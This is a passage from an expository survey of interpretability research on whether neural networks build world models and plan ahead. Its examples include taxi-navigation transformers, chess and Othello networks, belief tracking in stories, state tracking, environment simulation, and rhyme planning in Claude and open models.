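This gives each intersection its own direction $u_v$. The method identifies the taxi's position during a new ride by finding the intersection whose average is closest to the current activation. At layer 18 of 48, it was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections.

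They tested whether the network used these directions by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at intersection $X$, one move south of its goal, while another intersection $T$ is one move west of the goal. The correct move from $X$ is north, but from $T$ it would be east. At layer 11 the researchers made the edit

$$h' = h + \alpha u_T - \beta u_X$$

and checked whether the network now chose the move that leads from $T$ to the goal. In the 200 cases they used to tune the edit, it did so 93% of the time, against 0% with no edit and 8% when they used random intersections. In the full test, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of the 4,202 intersections they could test, and in more than half of cases for 94%.

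The researchers also tested whether the network represents the streets between intersections. They added one intersection's direction to the activations, supplied a legal move as the next token, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In a second test, probes predicted where each legal move would lead and were right 89.2% of the time, even for starting points excluded from their training.

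The network keeps a running estimate of where the taxi is. On rides of about 30 moves, the researchers could read the current intersection with 99.8% accuracy. When they removed the position information stored at earlier tokens, accuracy fell to 14.8%, but keeping only the last six positions brought it back to 91.7%. Removing information about which moves the taxi had made had little effect. This suggests that the network updates its recent position rather than adding up the whole route from the start each time.

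The model chooses among legal turns using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. Part of the residual stream represents the direction of the destination as an angle around a circle, which they could read with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set this angle to a direction of their choice, the taxi travelled that way, again with a median error of 18 degrees over 12 moves. Removing the compass left more than 99% of moves legal but reduced success on the longest trips from 94% to 23%.

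### How an accurate map leads to illegal turns

The network has 4,516 intersection directions but only 1,600 dimensions to hold them, and most of their variation lies in just 244. The directions therefore overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages only 48 degrees.

Suppose the taxi is at $A$ and the network represents this with a signal of strength $s$. An intersection $B$ whose direction is at an angle $\theta$ to $A$'s will then also appear partly active, with strength

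$$s\cos\theta + \text{noise}$$

At 48 degrees, $\cos\theta$ is about 0.67. If $s$ is 500, $B$'s value is 335 and $A$'s is 165 higher. If $s$ falls to 200, the gap shrinks to 66, and moderate noise can push $B$ above $A$. The network may then favour turns that are legal at $B$ but not at $A$.

The signal tends to weaken in situations that training rarely covers. Training routes began a median of 9 moves from the destination, while the routes used to reconstruct the map began a median of 32 moves away. Some rides had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of a sample of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test situations, but they accounted for 57% of the rides that went off the map.

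Many mistakes about position do no harm, because the network stores intersections with the same legal moves close together. If $A$ and $B$ both allow only north and east, confusing them can't produce an illegal turn, and the network can use recent positions to correct its estimate a step or two later. The 2025 study found the same kind of grouping in Othello and treated it as a shortcoming. In the taxi network, the grouping exists alongside a detailed map and protects against some errors.

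Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by what had gone wrong inside the network. They also tested repairs, such as strengthening the correct position signal or removing the noise around it. The last column gives the largest effect they reported.

| Type of failure | Share of illegal turns | What happens in the network | Illegal-turn probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 28.7% | The position signal is so weak that an unrelated intersection becomes the most active | 75%, by strengthening the signal |
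| Fatal slip | 24.7% | An overlapping intersection with different legal moves becomes the most active | 80%, by clearing noise |
| Silent slip | 23.9% | The correct intersection is still the most active, but others add support for an illegal turn | 90%, by clearing noise |
| Give-up slip | 16.2% | A signal to end the route appears late in a long ride, along with high noise | 74%, by clearing noise |
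| Unlucky draw | 6.0% | The network gives illegal turns less than 0.1% probability in total, but the sampler draws one | None tested |
| Unclassified | 0.5% | No clear pattern | None tested |

The researchers also produced the failure on purpose. In rides where the network was working normally, they strengthened its already slightly active representation of a wrong intersection. At the highest strength, the network's top choice became an illegal turn in 48% of cases, and every one of these turns would have been legal at the wrong intersection.

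Finally, they added the correct position signal after every move in the original tests. The share of rides that stayed on the map rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success in the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The repair needs an outside program that already has the correct position, so it can help diagnose the fault but is not a practical fix. Many failures remain in the detour and compression tests, so a weak position signal explains only part of the network's poor results there.

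### Having a map, finding a position and choosing a route

The two analyses partly disagree about what a world model is. Vafa and colleagues count a network as having recovered the map only if it allows all the valid routes and no others, and the taxi network clearly fails that test. But it does have a world model if the term means an internal structure that matches the city and that the network uses.

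The behavioural tests also measured something other than what they seemed to. In the compression test, the low scores came from long, unfamiliar continuations. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection from the network after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, even though the network still represented the starting intersection correctly in almost every case.

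Having a map, locating oneself on it and navigating by it are separate abilities, and other taxi networks combine them differently. The network trained on shortest routes has a working goal compass, with an error of about 26 degrees, but a very poor map. The researchers could reliably read only 12.7% of its intersections, so the original doubts about the map are well supported for this network. A smaller network trained on random walks has a map about as good as the large network's but loses track of its position only a third as often. Its size may not be the reason, because it also went through the training data six times instead of once.

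The capacities also develop at different times. After 3,000 steps of one 300,000-step training run, the network represented the exact set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but researchers could reliably read only 22% of the intersections themselves. An illegal turn alone doesn't show whether the cause was a missing street, a lost position or chance in sampling.

### Opponents that search for mistakes

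Balogh and Jelasity looked for chess positions in which networks would break the rules. They trained 24 transformers using different sets of games and training methods, then had each one play black against a program. On each turn, the program chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

A network is sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves, and none of the networks was sound. One trained on 10 million random games broke the rules in 97% of matches against this opponent, although networks trained on datasets of that size chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary tests. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in fewer than 40% of matches, but the rate rose to 86% when its matches began with 60 random moves. Its lower failure rate had come largely from staying in the kinds of positions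 that people normally reach.

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the internal board affects the moves. They used another opponent, which chose moves that made a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible, and this attack was much weaker. When the network trained on random games did respond illegally, only 14% of its illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. That board was usually accurate enough to rule out the move, but the network made it anyway. They conclude that in most of their networks the board has little or no causal role.

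That conclusion may be too strong. The study's probes read the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing the next move, and the study didn't test edits to the board at earlier layers. In the taxi network, position edits worked best at layer 11 of 48. A chess network could use its board in the middle layers and retain an unused copy at the end. The attacks are much better evidence that the networks break the rules than evidence of why they do.

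### Which statistics shape the internal map

A simpler experiment shows how a map can form. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers that predict the steps of a random walker on a grid, which must reach an endpoint after exactly 20 steps. The task has three versions: one with a single endpoint, one with two possible endpoints and one with obstacles. An ideal predictor needs only the walker's position and the number of steps taken so far, so it can ignore the order of the earlier moves.

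The networks find this summary in one operation. In the first layer, attention takes a nearly equal average over all earlier moves. Opposite moves have opposite vectors, so they cancel out:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{c_i} \approx A\,\frac{x_t}{t}$$

Here $a_{c_i}$ is the vector for the $i$th move, $x_t$ is the walker's position after $t$ steps, and $A$ is a fixed matrix. After the moves right, right, up and left, the walker is one square right and one square up from the start, so the average represents (0.25, 0.25). The network adds a separate signal for the number of steps. Together, position and the number of steps explained 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations at this point.

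This information goes beyond what the next step requires. In the version with obstacles, three positions have identical next-step probabilities but different futures, and the networks still represent them separately, much as the belief-state networks do. When the networks had trained well, the internal map right after attention was nearly the same for all three tasks, and only later layers turned it into task-specific predictions. So the statistics that matter for the walker's whole future shape this early map, while next-step statistics shape the final layers.

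Networks with different architectures can predict equally well but differ in how easy their maps are to find. The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, an older design that carries one internal state from step to step, and these predicted just as well. Probes could read the walker's position from them too, but it was mixed with other information and didn't form a distinct stage. The experiment didn't test the networks on unfamiliar kinds of walks, which the taxi network had handled poorly.

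### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The 2025 study of Othello also asked whether a network that predicts the movement of planets learns the law behind it. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the next position were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

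$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsense such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and a different formula for each sample of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had direct access to the masses and positions. They concluded that the transformer behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb.

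Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to the tokens. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighbouring intervals started out with unrelated vectors, and training only partly brought them into the right order. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in the network's internal space, which made the distance $r$ hard to compute. Networks that took ordinary numbers as input, with noise added during training to keep small errors from building up, predicted orbits more accurately than those using tokens.

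What these networks represented depended on how much of the past they could access. With 100 earlier positions, probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and probes could read the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction, because they indicate how fast the planet is moving and the force indicates how that motion will change. For a short time interval $\Delta t$,

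$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,r_i}{\lVert r_i \rVert^3}$$

where $r_i$ is now the planet's position relative to the sun and $M$ is the sun's mass.

Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation, so they didn't establish what the original network had learned. They also relied on probes, so they didn't establish that their own networks used the quantities the probes could read. Still, a failed search for Newton's law doesn't show that a network has no model of orbits. It may have fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did decades before Newton. The networks that received more past positions also predicted more accurately, so training them to predict the next position did little to favor a switch from ellipses to forces.

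## World models in networks trained on ordinary text

Ordinary text covers everything people write about, so researchers have no complete record to check a network against, as they do with the board in a game. Critics have also argued that text alone can't teach a network about anything outside text.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The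 octopus can't help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with any object.

The argument has three premises:

- Meaning is a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$ between expressions $E$ and the communicative intents $I$ that people use them to convey, and these intents concern things outside language.
- A language model's training data contain only expressions.
- Expressions alone carry too little information for a learner to recover the relation.

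If all three are true, a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning. This conclusion doesn't apply to models that also learn from images or from the results of running programs.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. They argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and ants might use pheromones as stamps, because something is a stamp by virtue of its connection with payment, letters and delivery. Another reply accepts that meaning depends on reference but holds that speakers can refer to things they have had no contact with. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy because they belong to a community that uses the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by the philosopher Matthew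 Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen that language models may be able to refer to things in the same way.

The third premise is easier to test experimentally. Piantadosi and Hill point out that people's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so a learner may be able to work backwards from the text to the concepts, much as astronomers can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) adds that a collection of text is more than form, because people who understood the language produced it. That argument is weak on its own, since people who wrote inscriptions in undeciphered scripts also understood them, and this doesn't help anyone read the inscriptions.

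Learning meaning from text also has formal limits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a proof that a learner can emulate meaning from text alone if the language is transparent enough, but that the task can become uncomputable when the same expression has different values in different contexts, as "here" does. The proof doesn't rule out learning a good deal about ordinary language. The experiments below test how much structure networks recover from text, but they can't settle whether that structure counts as meaning.

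### Places, dates and colours

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that linear probes could read the coordinates of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 models. They described these representations as basic ingredients of a world model. The main evidence came from probes, so it showed more clearly that the activations matched the world than that the models used this information. Some of the geographic information could also have come directly from word counts.

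Experiments on colour answer the octopus example more directly. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 experiment in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour space, and another in which a few labelled examples were enough to align a model's arrangement of colours with the real one. If the octopus has worked out that "orange" lies between "red" and "yellow", and someone shows it labelled samples of red and yellow, it has a good chance of picking out orange. It still needs those samples, so text seems to supply the relations between colours but not their connection to anything visible.

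### Who believes what in a story

Stories make better tests of use, because researchers write them and so know exactly what a reader should track. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied short scenes like this one. Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other is doing. What does Carla believe the cup contains?

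The answer is coffee, and if the question were about the bottle, it would be "unknown". The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model with 80 layers. Its method resembles a cloakroom, where one half of a ticket stays with the coat and the owner keeps the other half:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the names and containers include markers of order. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the bottle is the first container and the cup the second.
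2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" includes copies of the markers for Carla and the cup, as well as its own marker as the second drink.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their markers reach the last position in the prompt by layer 34. Attention finds the earlier position with the same pair of markers and brings back "second drink".
4. The last position holds "second drink" until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this marker to find the second drink in the story and retrieves the word "coffee".

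Attention does the matching by comparing vectors. The last position produces a query $q$ from its markers, each earlier position $j$ produces a key $k_j$, and information flows from position $j$ with a weight proportional to

$$e^{q \cdot k_j}$$

Matching markers give a large $q \cdot k_j$, so most of the information comes from the right drink.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on a second story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and changed the drinks, so that Carla's cup came first and contained tea. They copied the activations at the last position from this run into the run on the original story. After layer 56, the copy changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the model had already retrieved the word. Copying from layers 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The proposed mechanism predicts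 this error, because the copied marker means "first drink" and the first drink in the original story is beer.

The model needs an extra step when the story includes a sentence such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions". It marks that sentence in layers 10 to 23, and after layer 31 the positions in the question hold the information the model uses to treat Carla as aware of Bob's drink. Between layers 23 and 31, editing the activations at either the sentence or the question alone had no effect, but editing both together did. This is what we would expect if the model has to match a mark on the sentence with one in the question.

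These interventions are strong evidence that the language model builds and uses a small model of the scene. Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and in a separate set of stories. But all 80 cases were ones the language model had answered correctly, and each story had only two characters and two objects. In the basic scene, Carla believes her cup contains what she put in it, so a record of who did what is enough to answer. The results with sentences about who can see whom are better evidence that the language model tracks beliefs as well as events, although the researchers couldn't establish exactly what information it retrieves when it uses those sentences.

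### Objects that change places

Keeping track of a situation is harder when later events rearrange the results of earlier ones, as in the game where someone shuffles cups and asks which one hides the ball. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on a version of this task with three or five objects. Many other problems, including some that involve following code, can be reduced to the five-object version. Most of the models started from Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text, and learned from sequences of 100 rearrangements.

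An obvious method is to apply each move to the current order, but a network that updated the order once per layer would need as many layers as moves. The researchers found no evidence of this method. Instead, the networks combined neighbouring moves:

$$a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4 = (a_1 a_2)(a_3 a_4)$$

Here $a_1$ is the first rearrangement, $a_2$ the second, and so on. One layer combines pairs and the next combines pairs of pairs. The length covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. Each intermediate result describes what a run of moves would do to any starting order, not the order of the objects at a particular moment. The taxi network, by contrast, keeps a running estimate of its position.

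Some networks also used a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. A network can add up the parities of the moves in its early layers. Three objects have six possible orders, and knowing the parity rules out three of them. The network then combines moves in the usual way to choose among the other three.

Probes and patching both supported this account. Probes for the final order became more accurate with depth, at a roughly exponential rate, and probes could read parity from early layers only in the networks that used the shortcut. In the patching tests, the researchers changed the first move of a sequence and then restored the original activations for part of it. At deeper layers they had to restore a much longer stretch to recover the original answer, as expected if each layer passes the first move's effect further along. The two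 kinds of test always sorted the networks into the same groups. Something as minor as the order of the training examples could affect which method a network learned.

Both methods worked almost perfectly on sequences up to about the training length, but accuracy fell steeply on longer ones. Networks without the parity shortcut generally lost less accuracy on these longer sequences. Li, Guo and Andreas trained all the networks specifically for this task, so they leave open whether models use the same methods when reading ordinary descriptions of events.

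Larger models also have trouble with long sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, a test that separates easy updates from hard ones. With an easy update, such as setting $x$ to 4 and later to 2, a reader only has to find the latest value. With a hard one, such as swapping $x$ with $y$ or adding 5 to $x$, a single missed step can make the final answer wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on the easy updates, but their accuracy on swaps and additions fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Real code often includes such updates, so this weakness isn't confined to artificial puzzles.

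### Predicting what an action will do

A model can continue a familiar story well and still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. In 2018 the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that networks trained on prediction can learn only associations, which don't determine the results of interventions. Butkus and Kriegeskorte reply in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (2025) that text is full of interventions. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, for example, Alice eats a cake to find out whether it will make her grow or shrink.

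They tested the idea with an artificial language that described 59,049 small causal systems, each with four variables. Suppose one rule is $V_2 = V_1 + U_2$, where $U_2$ is random noise, and we observe $V_1 = 1$ and $V_2 = 1.1$. The noise must have been 0.1, so if someone had set $V_1$ to 2, $V_2$ would have been 2.1. For most of the systems, they trained a transformer on both noisy measurements and worked-out answers to counterfactual questions like this one. For 1,000 systems, they trained it only on measurements, and its answers to counterfactual questions were off by 0.016 on average. Always guessing the average answer would have given an error of about 2.2.

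Butkus and Kriegeskorte also changed one causal link in the network's activations, and its answers changed to match the altered system. They showed only one example, at a layer where the probe for that link was right 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The network's accurate answers are therefore much better evidence than the edit that it learned causal structure. The experiment shows that predicting text can teach causal structure when the text describes interventions clearly enough, but ordinary text rarely does.

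*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in five text-based simulated environments. The model received the history so far and an action, such as opening a drawer, and had to predict the environment's response. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions from each environment.

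| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

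GPT-5's score on the household tasks rose from 35% to 67% when it was given three examples. So ordinary training gives these models useful expectations about what actions do, but the details of a particular environment mostly have to come from examples or further training. Where a correct response could be worded in several ways, the scores understate what the models can do. On the other hand, in the household and science environments the models received a full description of the starting state, including things an agent couldn't see.

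A model can also predict a response correctly while misrepresenting the state of the environment. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file may produce no informative output. A model could correctly predict an empty response without representing that the file is gone, and the error would show only when someone asks for a list of files.

Longer tests can reveal such mistakes. Li, Wang and colleagues had other models complete whole tasks inside the trained Qwen model's simulation, then replayed their actions in the real environment. In household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions the same models had chosen in the real environment. The figure was 91% for science experiments and 92% for text adventures, but only 67% for online shopping, where the main problem was predicting search results. When the shopping simulation started from real results,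 GPT-4o's figure rose from 56% to nearly 100%. Errors therefore build up quickly when the model has to invent facts that it can't work out from the history, but not in every task.

Unfamiliar behaviour also caused problems. A simulator trained only on GPT-4o's actions in the science environment worked poorly for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose actions succeeded only 49% as often on replay as in the real environment. Training on actions from four different models raised this to 81%, even though none of the actions came from GPT-4o-mini. The original simulator had partly learned what happens when a competent agent acts, rather than what any action would do.

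*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found similar limits in a broader test, which covered seven domains including web search, programming and phone apps. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real response and scored it for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency. A Qwen model trained specifically to simulate environments had the highest average, 58.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.4 with 58.3, Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 54.6. Search was the hardest domain, with a top score of 37.8, and predictions scored lowest overall on factual accuracy. Some of these failures come from missing facts rather than a poor grasp of what actions do, since no model can work out the contents of a web page it has never seen.

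### One model or many?

Some evidence suggests that networks share what they learn across domains. When the Qwen researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning only to predict the output of a computer terminal, its scores also rose by 11.5 points in programming, 11.8 in search and 5.0 in using software tools. They attribute this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. However, the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may mainly have learned how to approach the prediction task.

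StateBench provides evidence against a single world model shared across different wordings. It presents the same sequences of updates in six formats. Some of the smaller models tested tracked constants almost perfectly in one format but performed near chance when the same problem was about named spreadsheet cells. A network with one general way of representing changing objects should be much less sensitive to the wording.

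The results so far suggest that networks trained on text have many partial models of particular situations. A network can represent who poured which drink, where a city lies or what a command will do without combining these in one model. To demonstrate a unified model, researchers would need to change one fact inside a network and find that all the predictions depending on it change together. For example, if they changed Carla's represented location from the restaurant to the street, the network should change its predictions about what she can see, what she believes about Bob's drink and how long she would take to fetch her cup. Nobody has yet demonstrated this across the range of things people write about.

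## Planning ahead within the network

The world models described so far represent the state of a game, a city or a story. A network can also represent words that it hasn't written yet. Whether this counts as planning depends on what effect the representation has before the network writes the word.

### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence of planning is that a probe can predict a later token from the network's current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could also predict the later numbers very well when a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although this task requires no planning.

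Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two further conditions. In forward planning, the early representation must cause the network to write the later word, so deleting or replacing the representation changes that word. In backward planning, the same representation must also cause the network to write intervening words that make the later word fit.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a network may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning. But the network would probably write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" would have no effect on that word.

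Only backward planning is planning in a strong sense, which means choosing earlier steps because of where they lead. In the Texas example, no earlier step depends on the goal. Keeping a word until it is time to write it is closer to memory than to planning.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

English has a very small test of backward planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article depends on a noun that comes after it. Suppose the only possible continuations are "an accountant", with probability 0.7, and "a bookkeeper", with probability 0.3. The correct probability of "an" is then the total probability of the nouns that take it:

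$$p(\text{an}) = \sum_{n \text{ takes "an"}} p(n) = 0.7$$

This is a simple case of exact prediction requiring information about the future.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. When the right answer was "a", the more common article, every model chose it more than 80% of the time. When the right answer was "an", only the largest model was right that often, and the two smallest always chose "a".

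The researchers used transcoders to see how the largest model planned ahead. A transcoder imitates one of the network's MLPs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The researchers found features for "accountant" that were active at the word "is", before the model had written the article. These features activated others that favoured "an".

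Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" when it was correct. In cases that a model had got wrong, multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. The edits had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the models favour "a" anyway.

One of two less interesting explanations for this result is that the internal direction for "accountant" happens to resemble the one for "an", so it raises the score of "an" directly. The researchers tested this by holding all the other features fixed, which left only direct effects. The edits then did much less, so most of their effect must pass through the intermediate features.

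The second explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen respond with another task, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the next word is "1". The model is much less likely to treat "is 1 dog left" as a single unit. Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could often work out the number but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog". The largest model's success is good evidence of backward planning, but the plan reaches only one word past the word it affects.

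### Rhymes in Claude

A rhyming couplet needs a longer plan, because the last word of the second line has to both rhyme and make sense. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

In a shorter account of the work, Anthropic wrote that the researchers had originally guessed that Claude was writing word by word, with little forethought. Instead, they found a representation of "rabbit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Editing representations of the planned word changed the rhyme and also the words leading up to it, which is evidence of both forward and backward planning.

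*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) reports a similar test on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight."

The researchers then swapped the strengths of "fight" and "light" in the model's activations and changed nothing else. The line now ended in "morning light", with "coming" replaced by "morning", which suits "light" much better.

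This is a clear example of backward planning, but it is only one couplet, and the study gives no success rate for rhymes. The changed word also comes immediately before the rhyme, and the researchers made the exchange at every position in the text. The result therefore shows that the planned word affects the word before it, but it is weaker evidence that the model composed the whole line with the ending in mind.

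### Rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines on 43 topics. The largest model they analysed produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, but with little early planning. Partway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line became active. These led the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

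The researchers next replaced the features for the original rhyme sound with those for a different one. The larger models then ended the line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The edit also changed some of the words leading up to the rhyme, but this alone doesn't show that they suited the new rhyme.

To check for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of each line and asked the model to finish it while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the edited lines had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them than after the original lines, but it did so about equally often after both. Without steering, the model still returned to the original rhyme after the edited lines in nearly 60% of cases, so there was little sign of backward planning.

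The larger models showed some exceptions. In a few couplets, features for a particular word, such as "night", became active shortly before the model wrote it. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features while the model continued children's stories, it sometimes wrote a whole fitting phrase, such as "in the night". They think this may be an early form of planning that becomes more reliable in larger models.

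Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a network keeps information about its upcoming rhyme. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. Probes could often read the rhyme at the line break. In the largest model of each family, they read it clearly better there than at the first word of the new line.

They then used patching to test whether the models relied on this information. For example, one prompt began "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and when they copied in activations from a run where the line ended in "fear", the model could finish with "and hoped that someone would appear". Patching the last word of the first line worked well in most models.

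In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Around layer 30 of 62, the last word of the first line stopped having much effect and the line break began to have one. Five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer from the word to the line break. In the other models, patching the line break had almost no effect, although probes could detect the rhyme there in some of them. Those models seem to retrieve the rhyme from the first line when they generate the rhyming word.

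The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its uncertainty range is 48% to 78%. The experiment also measured only whether the final word rhymed, so even Gemma's result is evidence only of forward planning. Ma and Rui report that *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) had already found by steering that most open models with up to 30 billion weights rely on the last word of the first line.

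### How far ahead, and how many possibilities

Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the token that a model would write a given number of steps later. In ordinary text, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only how often each token occurs. Probes predicted the rhyme words in their couplets much better, even though those words also came about eight tokens after the line break. So these models carry information about more distant tokens when the task requires it.

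Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found the same dependence on the task without using probes. They compressed a network's activations into a limited set of codes and measured how much one code reveals about another. The measure, mutual information, is

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

It is zero when knowing $A$ gives no information about $B$. Here $A$ summarised the network's processing of the prompt, and $B$ summarised its state just before it wrote a particular later token.

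Researchers trained small transformers on several tasks. When the task was sentences from an artificial grammar, the network's activations contained only about a fifth as much information about the state ten tokens later as about the next state. When the task was finding a path through a graph, the information didn't fade with distance in this way. If the path had two nodes between start and goal, the network's early activations contained more information about the second node than the first, as we would expect if the network partly worked backwards from the goal, as in the easy solution to the star-shaped graphs.

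The graph puzzles also tested branch awareness, meaning whether a network represents correct continuations that it doesn't use. Each puzzle had two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. In puzzles the network solved, the ratio of its information about the correct path it hadn't written to its information about the decoy was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for longer ones. Networks trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.3 and 1.8, so this training had no consistent advantage.

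A plan may also become firmer as the model writes. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models for long lists of guesses at people's heights. They then tried to predict each number from the model's activations eight tokens earlier. The share of variation they could explain rose as the list went on, to nearly 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and close to 100% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

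Yan and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. If $I$ is the text so far and $s$ is a possible complete response, then

$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\,P(s)$$

One argument is that a prompt written by a person leaves the model fairly uncertain, so its general expectations $P(s)$ strongly influence the first plan. As the model writes more, the text becomes more familiar and the plan settles.

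In a second experiment, the researchers showed the models 64 random numbers and asked for more from the same source. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but it averaged 9.4 when Llama continued from numbers it had written itself. Qwen's average rose only from 8.5 to 10.2, which could easily have been due to chance.

The experiments don't establish that the models were following a plan. In the height task, the models always wrote their most probable token, so a list could settle into a regular pattern. Later numbers would then be predictable from earlier ones, as in 0, 2, 4, 6, even without a plan. Editing activations could have helped to separate the two explanations, but Yan and colleagues didn't do this.

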